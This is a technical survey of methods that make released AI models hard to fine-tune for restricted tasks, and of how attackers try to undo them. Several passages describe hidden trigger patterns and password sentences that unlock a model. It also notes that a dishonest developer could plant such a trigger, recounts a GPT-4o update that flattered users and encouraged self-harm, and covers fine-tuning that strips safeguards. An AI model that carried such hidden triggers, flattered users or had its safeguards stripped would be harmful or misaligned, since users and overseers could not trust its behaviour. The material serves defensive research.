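# Restricting which tasks a released AI model can be adapted to

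## What it means to restrict a model's adaptation

Restricting a model's adaptation means changing a trained AI model before release so that other people cannot easily retrain it for purposes the developer wants to block, but can still use and retrain it for everything else. The developer of an image model might want hospitals to adapt it to X-rays, but not want anyone to adapt it to guess ethnicity from a face. Research on the problem started with commercial image classifiers, which companies wanted to protect as property. It has since moved on to language models and concerns about weapons.

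A neural network uses numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Developers first pre-train a network on a large, general dataset. Someone with a narrower task can then fine-tune the network by starting from the pre-trained weights, instead of random ones, and training further on a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, which means using what a network learned on one task for another.

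Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a network. Another method, which takes less compute, is to freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Researchers call it probing when the user trains a new final part, or head, on top of a frozen network. The choice of method can affect accuracy a good deal. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adapted a classifier pre-trained on ten classes of photographs to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten other classes. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 84.8% accuracy, while training only a new last layer gave 44.5%.

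Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between these two. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes training two thin matrices, A (m by r) and B (r by n), with r far smaller than m or n. The adapted model then uses W + (α/r)AB in place of W, where α is a scaling constant. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA works well when the changes fine-tuning makes are simple enough to fit into such a small correction, which they often are. According to the review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA's inventors matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters, though later comparisons found LoRA behind on code and mathematics. Anyone who holds the weights can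 use any of these methods, so blocking only one does little to restrict adaptation.

### Why release ends the developer's control

A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working whatever the developer does. Input and output filters do not help either, since a user who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off, and the developer cannot see what happens there.

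Legal restrictions are also hard to enforce once a model is released. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out that a licence depends on users respecting it and on courts being able to reach those who don't, and that Meta's Llama model leaked onto file-sharing networks despite a restricted-access policy. The developer still controls the weights themselves until release.

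How much this matters depends partly on how hard the fine-tuning is. Henderson and colleagues thought that small adapters and compressed weights made it possible to fine-tune even the largest models on ordinary hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest current models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that a single modification can be enough, since whoever makes it can share the altered copy with everyone else. Casper and colleagues say that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

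### From ownership to applicability

The idea of building a restriction into the weights came from efforts to protect models as property, since a good model is expensive to make and easy to copy. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the existing remedies into two kinds. Ownership verification lets a developer prove that a suspect copy is theirs, for example by embedding a watermark in the weights, training the model to respond oddly to a secret trigger, or extracting a fingerprint from its behaviour. These methods help in a dispute after a theft but don't stop the thief from using the model. Usage authorization tries to prevent unauthorized use, typically by encrypting the weights with a secret key or by deriving the key from the hardware of a particular device.

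Wang and colleagues observed that key-based schemes let a user with a valid key run the model on any data, and that a leaked key lets anyone use it. They proposed limiting the data a model works on rather than who may use it, and called this applicability authorization. Their example is a company such as Meta that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to keep it from being used by teenagers. The company wants the system to fail outside the setting it was built for, even though nobody has stolen it, and Wang and colleagues noted that the idea has uses well beyond protecting intellectual property. Their method, non-transferable learning (NTL), trains a model to stay accurate on permitted data and perform badly on restricted data.

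That restriction dealt with people who use a model without changing it. Deng and colleagues objected that a user can undo it by fine-tuning on only a few restricted samples, and they introduced the stricter goal of non-fine-tunable learning, in which performance on the restricted domain should stay poor even after the user fine-tunes on it. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Probe-Me-Not*, later took up the narrower case of probing, in which someone can get round NTL by training a new head on restricted data for a few passes. Two years before Deng and colleagues, Henderson and colleagues had set much the same goal, which others call model immunization, but they were worried about misuse involving neurotoxins and the tracking of dissidents rather than piracy. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) connects the two lines of work by describing its problem as a version of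 the more general programme of "domain authorization" that Wang and colleagues began.

### Domain, task and capability

A developer may restrict a data domain, meaning a kind of input, such as photographs of faces; a task on that data, such as inferring ethnicity from a face; or a capability, such as designing a pathogen. Papers readily switch between these, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

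Deng and colleagues show how restricting a domain differs from restricting a task in practice. They offer two ways to score failure during training. One needs restricted images with their labels and suppresses only the classification those labels describe, so a developer can block racial classification of faces and leave other classifications of the same faces working. The other needs only the images and pushes the model towards an even guess on every classification of them, which blocks racial profiling but also any harmless sorting of portraits. How narrow a restriction can be therefore depends partly on the data the developer has collected. Ding and colleagues consider a developer who has no restricted images and can only describe the theme in words, and so must generate synthetic pictures to stand in for the real ones.

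A capability is harder to define than either, because it isn't limited to one kind of input or one labeled question. Designing a pathogen, for example, draws on reading, general biology, planning and troubleshooting, most of which have honest uses. Casper and colleagues list harmful capabilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones as an open problem, and give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as the example. Researchers therefore use proxies, chiefly WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that scores low on such a test may still be able to help with the harmful task. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

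### Three tests

A developer who says that a model is restricted may be claiming any of several things, and three tests keep the claims apart.

The easiest test to pass is failure as released, meaning that the model does badly on restricted data without further training. The result is informative only if an unprotected model would have done well. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on one of two image collections with the same classes, CIFAR and STL. The classifiers scored 65.7% on the other collection, so a defence would have something to suppress. But the unprotected classifier in Deng and colleagues' experiment, which was built for ten different classes, scored 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning, about what guessing would give. It therefore passed this test without any protection, and fine-tuning then raised its score to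 84.8%.

A restriction on released weights should be judged by whether the model still fails at the restricted task after fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong from weak resistance, using a threshold that the defender sets on a chosen measure of harmfulness. A model with strong resistance never crosses the threshold, however much it is fine-tuned. Weak resistance means the model eventually crosses it, but only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Nearly all practical methods aim for weak resistance, so it matters whether an attack is measured in steps, time or money. Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

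The last test is whether the model remains useful to permitted users. The protected model should do its original job about as well as before, and people should still be able to fine-tune it for permitted tasks, a property called benign adaptability. Early work tended to check only performance on the original job. Deng and colleagues require accuracy on the original task but set no formal requirement for new permitted ones, and Henderson and colleagues largely leave preserving fine-tunability to future research. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* does define this property, which it calls trainability: on a harmless dataset, the protected model should reach the same performance as the unprotected one in a similar number of steps. The model must do poorly on that dataset beforehand, or there is nothing to learn. The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody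 can fine-tune for anything is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. The best reason to require it, also given in the paper, is that honest users who cannot adapt a model will be under pressure to break the defence themselves.

### Training from scratch as the benchmark

How badly should a protected model do after fine-tuning before anyone calls the defence a success? Henderson and colleagues gave the answer that most later work has adopted. The defence succeeds if an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model. They put the head start that a released model gives into a formula:

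E(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(ρ, Dₙ))

Here θ stands for the released weights and ρ for random ones, Dₙ is a set of n training examples for the harmful task, f is a fine-tuning method, and M measures performance. Each maximum is taken over all the fine-tuning methods the attacker has the resources to try. If E(n) is zero or less, the released weights save the attacker no data. When data are plentiful, even a random network may eventually learn the task, and the released weights save compute instead. That saving is the compute needed to reach a given performance from random weights, minus the compute needed from the released ones.

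The benchmark of training from scratch also limits what any defence can do. An attacker who finds the released weights worse than a random starting point can replace them with random numbers and train the same network. In Deng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the unprotected model gave 84.8% accuracy, training from scratch gave 62.7%, and fine-tuning the protected model gave 15.2%. An attacker who got 15.2% could still train from scratch and reach 62.7%, so the defence can take away only about 22 points, the difference between 84.8% and 62.7%. Deng and colleagues also say that training from scratch is the attacker's worst case, and they count a result between those two figures as partial success for the attacker.

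Sometimes pre-training gives too little advantage on a task for a defence to remove. Henderson and colleagues wanted to stop a small language model from learning to identify gender in professional biographies, but found that a randomly initialised model passed 90% accuracy with ten examples. Pre-training gave a large enough advantage only after they replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". By contrast, few attackers could train a large language model from scratch, so a defence that really forced them to do so would be very valuable. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes attackers who can afford this, treating them as a problem for controls on computing power. However, if someone else has released an equally capable model without protection, an attacker can use that one more cheaply than training from scratch. Henderson and colleagues raise this objection to access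 controls, and it applies equally here.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to define immunization for simple linear models. A model counts as immunized if learning the harmful task by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, is much harder from the model's features than from the raw data, while the permitted task gets no harder to learn and the model maintains its original performance. Training on the raw data is the equivalent of training from scratch, since an attacker can always ignore the features.

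Keeping restricted material out of pre-training does less to prevent the head start than one would expect. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that safe data can also support a harmful task, because much of the knowledge transfers.

### What the attacker holds

A defence that stops one attacker may fail against another with better data. Hong and colleagues classify attackers by the data they can get. Some have only permitted data, but they can fine-tune on it to try to repair the damage done by the defence and restore performance on restricted data. Others have restricted data without labels, such as face photographs with no record of ethnicity, and can use unsupervised adaptation to train on the photographs alone. The strongest attackers have labelled restricted data and can run ordinary fine-tuning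 on the task the developer wanted to block.

The amount of data an attacker has matters as well as the kind. Hong and colleagues give their attackers a tenth of the training set. Deng and colleagues split the restricted training data evenly between defender and attacker, so that the defence has to hold against examples the defender did not use.

An adaptive attacker knows how the developer protected the model and chooses data, training method and settings to get round that defence. For instance, if a defence works by hindering gradient descent, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests trying Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Developers of open-weight models should probably assume that attackers are adaptive, since anyone can inspect the weights and most defences are described in published papers.

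Not every use of these methods needs to meet that standard. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates a safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and harden safeguards, from a security regime, where motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. The safety regime matters because fine-tuning on quite ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Even the security regime excludes attackers who can train a model from scratch or distil the released one, that is, train a new model to imitate its outputs.

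## Training a model to fail outside its authorized data

Non-transferable learning (NTL) aims mainly to make the released model fail on restricted data before any fine-tuning. One part of its loss is meant to make the failure harder to repair, but the training never simulates a user who fine-tunes the model on restricted data. Many later methods keep NTL's basic recipe, which combines an ordinary loss on one set of data with a reward for error on another.

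This is difficult because classifiers normally apply what they learn to similar data. Wang and colleagues trained one on MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits laid over varied backgrounds, and it correctly read 97.0% of the plain digits in MNIST. With NTL, that figure fell to 11.7%, about what guessing among ten digits would give, while accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 91.3% to an average of 89.2%. This form of NTL assumes that the two datasets share the same classes, as these do, and it restricts the data domain but not the task.

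### The training loss

Wang and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor Φ, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = Φ(x), and a classifier Ω, which turns those numbers into a probability for each class. They train the network on equal amounts of permitted and restricted data, all labelled.

The error on permitted images, L_S, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Wang and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an image with one correct label, its usual form reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. The error is zero when p is 1, is about 2.3 when the model gives ten classes equal probability, and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

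L_A is the same error on restricted images, where the developer wants it to be high. The simplest loss subtracts it:

L* = L_S − min(β, α·L_A)

Here α scales the reward for error and β caps it. Since training lowers the total, it pushes L_S down and L_A up.

Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in this version. The network might make all the necessary changes in the classifier, while the feature extractor went on producing much the same features for both kinds of image. An attacker could then repair the classifier with a few labelled restricted images. They therefore added a reward for separating the two sets of features, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar points are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

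MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(z, w)] + E[k(w, w′)], where k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²)

P and Q are the distributions of permitted and restricted features, z and z′ are random draws from P, w and w′ are random draws from Q, and E denotes an average. The function k scores similarity, giving 1 for identical points and almost 0 for distant ones. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. It rises as each set bunches together and moves away from the other. (In practice Wang and colleagues use five versions of k with different widths, and found that the choice of widths made little difference.)

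The complete loss is

L = L_S − min(β, α·L_A·L_dis), with L_dis = min(β′, α′·MMD)

where α and α′ are both 0.1, and β and β′ are both 1. Because the formula multiplies L_A by L_dis, error on restricted images earns nothing while the two sets of features coincide, and earns more the further apart they are.

When L_dis is at its maximum of 1, the reward for error is 0.1 × L_A, capped at 1. An L_A of 4 therefore lowers the loss by 0.4, and an L_A of 10 lowers it by 1. An L_A of 25 also lowers it by 1, where an uncapped term would lower it by 2.5. For a single image, an L_A of 10 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00005, so the reward keeps growing well past the point where the model is guessing at random and into confident error.

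Without a cap, the reward for error would come to dominate training. L_S cannot fall below zero, so it has little room to improve once the model classifies permitted images well, while L_A can grow without limit. Lowering the probability of the correct restricted label from one in a million to one in a billion makes no practical difference to accuracy, but it would lower an uncapped loss by about 0.7, enough to offset halving the probability the model gives to every correct permitted label. With the cap, the second term becomes constant once it reaches β, so its gradient is zero and training can improve only L_S. If a later step brings the error back under the threshold, the reward applies again.

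The scaling factor α seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.5 on three pairs of datasets, and accuracy on the restricted data stayed between 8.7% and 14.5%. Accuracy on the permitted data was less steady for the STL10 photographs, where it ranged from 82.9% to 88.0%.

### The information-theoretic motive

The reward for separation reverses a goal of information bottleneck theory. Under that theory, good features z keep everything relevant to the label y and carry no information about a nuisance n. A nuisance is something that affects how the input looks without bearing on its label, such as the background behind a digit. Wang and colleagues treat the domain itself as the nuisance and try to increase the mutual information I(z; n), which measures how much knowing the features reveals about the domain and should be zero under the theory.

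They start from an inequality:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

In the proof, label and domain affect the features only through the image, so the features cannot reveal more about label and domain together than they do about the image. That gives I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n), and the right-hand side splits into I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). Reducing what the features reveal about the label within a domain therefore leaves more room for them to reveal the domain, but does not guarantee that they will, which is another reason for the MMD term. Wang and colleagues prove that increasing the MMD raises I(z; n), assuming equally large domains whose features lie symmetrically around their centres. They also saw an estimate of I(z; n) rise during training on MNIST.

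The weaker part of Wang and colleagues' argument is the claim that raising the KL loss on restricted data lowers the information that the features hold about the labels. This is plausible while a model's accuracy is falling to chance, but it fails below chance, so high error does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. For example, a model that calls every 3 a 4 and every 4 a 5 has a huge loss and no correct answers, yet anyone who knows the rule can recover every label.

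The experiments are better evidence than the theory, at least for the model as released. Wang and colleagues used five collections of digits: MNIST, MNIST-M, scanned postal digits, house numbers from Google Street View and a synthetic set. They tested all twenty pairings of a permitted set with a restricted one. Accuracy on the restricted set was between 26.8% and 97.0% after ordinary training, and between 6.8% and 19.1% after NTL. Accuracy on permitted data fell by 1.0% to 2.3% of its original value. On VisDA, which has twelve object classes, one standard network's restricted accuracy fell from 45.2% to 8.9%, and its permitted accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.8%.

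### When the restricted data are unknown

A developer who wants a model to fail on everything except the permitted data may be unable to list or collect all the other data. Wang and colleagues generate artificial data close to the permitted set and treat it as restricted. They reason that a model that fails on this data should also fail on data further from the permitted set.

The images come from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator also receives a label, so that it can produce, say, a 7 on demand, and the discriminator also predicts the label. Once the generator imitates the permitted data well, Wang and colleagues freeze the discriminator and train the generator to drift away:

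L_aug = −min(d, MMD) + cross-entropy

The generator is rewarded here for increasing the MMD between the features of real and generated images, up to a chosen distance d. The cross-entropy term, another measure of classification error, penalises images that the discriminator no longer recognises as the intended digit. Without this term, the generator could increase the distance by producing noise, on which a model's failure would prove little.

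An unconstrained generator would always move in the direction that increases the distance fastest, so Wang and colleagues froze progressively larger parts of it to force it in other directions. They used five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5, and four directions, then trained the classifier on the resulting data with the ordinary NTL loss.

On digits, this source-only version was nearly as good as the version that sees the restricted data, but its results varied more. Accuracy on restricted data ranged from 6.0% to 39.2%. The highest figure came from a model trained on synthetic digits and tested on MNIST, where ordinary training gave 60.4%. Presumably none of the generated neighbours looked enough like MNIST. Accuracy on permitted data fell by at most 2.4% of its original value.

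That figure leaves out the harm to honest users, whose data rarely match the developer's exactly. If a hospital gets a new scanner, its images may count as a different domain, and the source-only version is designed to fail on those. Naming the restricted domain does not entirely avoid the problem. Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) found in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* that NTL models also do worse on third-party domains not used in training.

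### A pattern that unlocks the model

The same generated data allow a stricter form of authorization, in which the model works only on permitted images that carry a particular pattern. Wang and colleagues create the pattern by adding a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which is three quarters of the pixels. On a scale of 0 to 255, they add 20 for simple digits, 80 for more complicated pictures and 100 for VisDA. Permitted images with the pattern form the new permitted domain. The restricted domain contains the same images without the pattern, and the generated neighbours both with and without it.

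Across the five digit collections, the resulting models scored between 88.9% and 98.9% on their own data with the pattern, and averaged between 9.1% and 19.2% on everything else. The restriction was weakest for the model trained on MNIST-M, which correctly identified 42.7% of MNIST digits with the pattern and 9.5% without it. Similarly, in tests on photographs, a model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 42.3% on STL10 with the pattern and 13.5% without it.

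These two leaks bear on an objection in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) that the protection fails if an attacker copies the pattern onto unauthorized images. The digit experiments tested this, and the model still failed on those images in most cases, so a leaked pattern gives an attacker less access than a leaked encryption key would. But it gives anyone full use of the permitted domain, and sometimes partial use of a related one. The pattern is also simple enough to work out from a single before-and-after pair of images. Wang and colleagues left making it hard to forge to future work.

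A developer can reverse the arrangement to prove ownership. The developer treats images with the pattern as restricted, so the model fails on them. On MNIST, such a model scored 98.9% on clean images and 10.2% on patterned ones, while an ordinary classifier scored 99.5% on both. The owner can demonstrate this gap in a dispute. Wang and colleagues tried six techniques for removing watermarks, including fine-tuning on 30% of the training data, and accuracy on patterned images stayed between 9.1% and 16.3%. However, an attack using correctly labelled restricted images would be a much harder test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest developer could use the same training to release a model with a hidden trigger.

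### What the variants change

Later methods mostly keep the overall aim and change either the data the developer needs or the way the model fails.

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, moved from images to text and dropped the labels on restricted data. Their method, UNTL, cannot reward wrong answers on restricted text, because it does not know which answers are wrong. It relies on separating the features instead:

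L = L_CE + β·L_DC − λ·min(c, MMD)

L_CE is the ordinary classification error on permitted text. L_DC is the error of an added domain classifier, which predicts from the features which domain a text came from. Training also lowers L_DC, so the underlying language model, BERT, learns features that make the domains easy to tell apart. The constants β and λ are weights, and c caps the reward for distance.

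Zeng and Lu tested UNTL on MultiNLI, a task with three possible answers and texts from five genres, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. A model trained normally on one genre scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. With UNTL, it scored between 32.6% and 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Average accuracy on permitted text fell only from 78.3% to 77.4%. The original NTL, which was given all the labels for the restricted text, did about equally well. Both ways of separating the features helped. Removing the MMD term raised average accuracy on restricted text from 35.3% to 43.1%, and removing the domain classifier lowered accuracy on permitted text to 74.0%.

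Zeng and Lu cite a theorem to explain why separation should be enough to make the model fail on restricted text. Under this theorem, error on a new domain is at most the error on the old one, plus half a measure of the distance between them, plus a constant. Greater distance raises this upper limit, which allows more error but does not guarantee it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier has never learned how to classify features in the region where restricted text ends up. Zeng and Lu found that it tends to give all restricted text the same label. They warn that accuracy can therefore be misleading, because the model would appear to do well if most of the restricted texts happened to have that label.

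Zeng and Lu also added two keys that restore access, for applications whose paying members may use the model on any input. One is a sentence placed before the input, "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." The other is an adapter, a small extra module that changes restricted inputs so that the model processes them like permitted ones. On restricted text, the sentence raised average accuracy from 36.0% to 69.7%, and the adapter raised it from 36.1% to 74.4%, roughly the level of an unprotected model. The adapter has 99,000 parameters, about 0.09% of BERT's size. This shows that a very small addition can restore a model that fails almost completely on restricted text. It does not show that an outsider could find such an adapter as easily, because Zeng and Lu trained theirs together with the model.

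Another group of variants replaces the open-ended reward for error with a specific wrong target. The developer can then minimise an ordinary loss, which needs no cap because it cannot fall below zero. In their survey of the field, Hong and colleagues say that training with such targets converges better.

Domain-specified optimization (DSO), the method of Wang, Chi and colleagues, trains the model to mislabel restricted data by moving each label along by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. When unlabelled restricted images are available, a version called TDSO shifts the model's own predictions in the same way and trains towards those. This approach has the problem with confident error described above. If the training succeeds perfectly, the model still recognises every restricted digit but reports the next one up, so a user who notices can reverse the shift to get the correct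 answer.

DSO can also work without any restricted data. It considers every reweighting of the permitted images within a set statistical distance of the original weighting, and finds the one with the highest wrong-label loss. It then trains the model to give wrong labels under that weighting, alongside ordinary training with the right ones. Wang, Chi and colleagues argue that a model which generalises badly under this mild shift will do even worse under a larger one. The method needs no image generator, but because it only reweights existing images, it covers a narrower sample of what a user might bring than generated images would. The researchers concede that other distance measures, which could allow for new images, are harder to compute with.

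*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents H-NTL, which focuses more on what the model learns to rely on. The paper's example is a wildlife park that trains a classifier on camels and sheep and doesn't want a zoo to use it. Pictures from both places have the same content, the animals, but differ in style, which includes the surroundings. Ordinary NTL rewards any features that separate the two domains, so the model might learn that desert means camel and grassland means sheep, and learn to ignore the animals in zoo pictures. It would pass the test, but it could fail on a camel standing on grass in the park, and an attacker might get it to work on zoo pictures by disguising them as park pictures.

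H-NTL first trains a separate network with two encoders, which compress each image into a content part and a style part. The content part is trained to predict the class, the style part to predict the domain, and the two together to reconstruct the image. The protected model then learns to reproduce the content part for permitted images and the style part for restricted ones. For restricted zoo photos, it would represent fences and enclosures, which are poor clues to the animal. This depends on style being only weakly related to the label in the restricted domain. If the zoo kept all its camels on sand, the style would be enough to identify them. When no restricted data are available, H-NTL changes the style of permitted images while keeping their content, for example by blurring or sharpening them.

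CUTI-domain also uses style, but it keeps the original reward for error on labelled restricted data and has no MMD term. It emphasises style features specific to the permitted domain, so that the model fails on images without them. If the restricted domain is unknown, the method adds images with randomly generated styles to those from Wang and colleagues' generator. *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to CUPI-domain, which uses features from several levels of the network.

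All of these methods require the permitted training data, which a developer may not have if they received a finished model or had to delete the data for privacy reasons. *MAP* (2024) is based on the hypothesis that some of a trained network's parameters matter mainly for the restricted domain, and it learns a mask of ones and zeros that switches those parameters off. It generates samples to substitute for the missing permitted data, so that it can preserve performance on the permitted domain. A further version uses no real data, because it also generates varied neighbouring domains. Hong and colleagues classify MAP as needing no restricted labels either, since it uses the model's own predictions instead.

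| Method | Data needed | How the model comes to fail |
|---|---|---|
| NTL | Permitted and restricted, both labelled; or permitted only, with generated neighbours | Reward for error and for separating features |
| UNTL | Labelled permitted text, unlabelled restricted text | Separation of features only |
| CUTI-domain | Permitted and restricted, both labelled; or permitted only, with generated styles | Reward for error, with emphasis on permitted style |
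| H-NTL | Permitted and restricted, both labelled; or permitted only, with altered copies | Restricted images mapped to style instead of content |
| DSO | Labelled permitted data; TDSO adds unlabelled restricted data | Every label shifted by one |
| MAP | A trained model and unlabelled restricted data; or the model alone | Mask that switches off selected parameters |

### NTLBench before any attack

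These methods are difficult to compare from their original papers, which use different networks, settings and data. Hong and colleagues built a common benchmark, NTLBench, around five methods with public code: NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues designed to withstand fine-tuning. The benchmark covers nine image datasets, each divided into domains that share classes. Within each dataset, Hong and colleagues pair each domain with the next, treat one as permitted and the other as restricted, and average the results. Every method uses the same network, VGG-13, with 64-by-64-pixel images and up to 50 passes through the training data.

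They tried five values around each method's original settings and kept whichever gave the best overall score on held-out data. This score is the average of permitted accuracy and restricted error:

OA = (permitted accuracy + 100% − restricted accuracy) / 2

NTLBench also includes 15 attacks, and none of the five methods withstands all of them. The scores show a problem even before any attack. The table lists these scores as accuracy in per cent, first on permitted data and then on restricted data.

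| Training | Average of nine datasets | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 / 43.0 | 66.4 / 36.9 | 45.6 / 9.9 |
| NTL | 76.3 / 14.8 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 7.6 / 1.4 |
| CUTI-domain | 76.9 / 12.2 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 14.0 / 2.0 |
| H-NTL | 79.0 / 15.3 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 |
| SOPHON | 74.4 / 18.1 | 45.9 / 17.6 | 30.1 / 2.5 |
| CUPI-domain | 69.6 / 10.4 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

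On average, every method cuts restricted accuracy from 43.0% to below 20% and lowers permitted accuracy by 4 to 13 points. CUTI-domain has the best overall score, and H-NTL lowers permitted accuracy the least. But the averages combine very different results. On digits, NTL cuts restricted accuracy from 56.0% to 12.2% and lowers permitted accuracy by only about two points. On CIFAR and STL, it cuts restricted accuracy from 65.7% to 9.9% and lowers permitted accuracy by about four points. Wang and colleagues first tested NTL on these kinds of data.

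The methods work less well on Office-Home and DomainNet, which have many more classes and whose domains include photographs, clip art and paintings. On Office-Home, NTL keeps almost all its accuracy on permitted data but reduces accuracy on restricted data only from 36.9% to 32.4%. CUTI-domain and H-NTL roughly halve accuracy on restricted data, but lose about 10 and 15 points respectively on permitted data.

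On DomainNet, the low restricted scores mostly reflect general damage to the model. NTL reduces permitted accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%, and CUPI-domain leaves a model that can do almost nothing. There is also little to suppress, because an ordinary model scores only 9.9% on the restricted domains. On the benchmark's overall score for DomainNet, ordinary training gets 67.9 and the best of the five methods, H-NTL, gets 65.6, so by that measure a developer would do better to release the model unprotected.

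## Restricting transfer through architecture, pruning and encoders

NTL and most of its variants adjust a network's weights by ordinary training, so a user with data for the restricted task can try to reverse the changes the same way. Three later methods aim to make the restriction harder to undo, each against a stronger attacker than the last. EncoderLock changes a few selected weights and is meant to resist an attacker who can only train a new head. Non-transferable pruning removes most of the weights and is meant to resist one who can retrain every weight. ArchLock chooses the network's layout before training and is meant to resist one who finds the best possible weights for the restricted task.

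### Locking an encoder

Companies such as OpenAI and Clarifai sell access to encoders, the part of a network that extracts features, and customers train their own heads on those features. NTL does little to stop customers from doing this for a restricted task. Ding and colleagues trained a new head on the USPS features of a model that had been trained with NTL to read MNIST-M digits and to fail on USPS, a dataset of scanned postal digits. The head scored 77.3% on USPS, compared with 94.7% for one trained on an unprotected encoder. NTL had moved the two datasets' features apart, but USPS images of the same digit still clustered together, so the new head could learn which digit each cluster represented.

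EncoderLock changes only those weights that matter much more for restricted data than for permitted data. It finds them by comparing gradients, which measure how fast the error changes as a weight changes:

score(w) = |∂L_A/∂w| / |∂L_S/∂w|

As before, L_A is the error on restricted images and L_S the error on permitted ones. In the standard settings, EncoderLock selects the 100 highest-scoring weights in each of up to 100 rounds, so it changes at most 10,000. It trains the selected weights to minimise

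L = L_S + log(1 + α·L_S/L_A), with α = 1,000

The second term falls as restricted error rises but can't go below zero, so it doesn't need a cap like NTL's. If L_S is 0.01, raising L_A from 1 to 10 lowers the term by 1.7, and raising it from 10 to 100 lowers it by only 0.6 more.

L_A depends on the head as well as the encoder, and attackers will train their own heads. So in each round, EncoderLock freezes the encoder, trains a randomly initialized head on restricted data, and then changes the encoder to make such heads fail. It stops when a new head's accuracy falls below a chosen target or when the number of changed weights reaches its limit.

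Ding and colleagues tested this on the same five digit collections as NTL, giving the attacker 10% of the restricted training data. With a VGG-11 network trained on MNIST, a new head's accuracy on USPS fell from 96.4% to 8.5%, while accuracy on MNIST fell only from 99.5% to 99.3%. The method did worse when the two collections were similar. An encoder for synthetic digits still allowed 41.4% accuracy on Street View house numbers, down from 90.4%.

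Larger heads didn't help the attacker. Ding and colleagues tried 16 designs with up to 136 million parameters, and none scored above 17.9% on USPS. Twelve scored exactly 17.89%, which suggests that they gave every image the same label. The features may no longer have contained useful information about the digits, or the information may have been there on a scale that the heads' training couldn't use. An attacker could test the second possibility with little compute by rescaling the features.

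### When the developer has no labels

If the restricted images have no labels, EncoderLock replaces classification error with a contrastive loss. This loss is low when two altered copies of one image get similar features and different images get different features. EncoderLock keeps the loss low for permitted images and raises it for restricted ones, which reduces the feature differences a head would need to classify them. This method doesn't need practice heads, but its results are less reliable. For example, with Street View numbers permitted and synthetic digits restricted, accuracy on the synthetic digits fell only from 97.0% to 94.0%.

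To handle cases where a developer has only a theme, such as "military vehicles", Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten prompts and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 pictures from them. They measured how similar the pictures from different prompts were and had GPT-4 rewrite prompts that overlapped too much. They tested this approach on real photographs of military vehicles, with ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, as the permitted domain.

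| What the developer had | Military vehicles | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| Labelled images | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| Unlabelled images | 18.3% | 93.4% |
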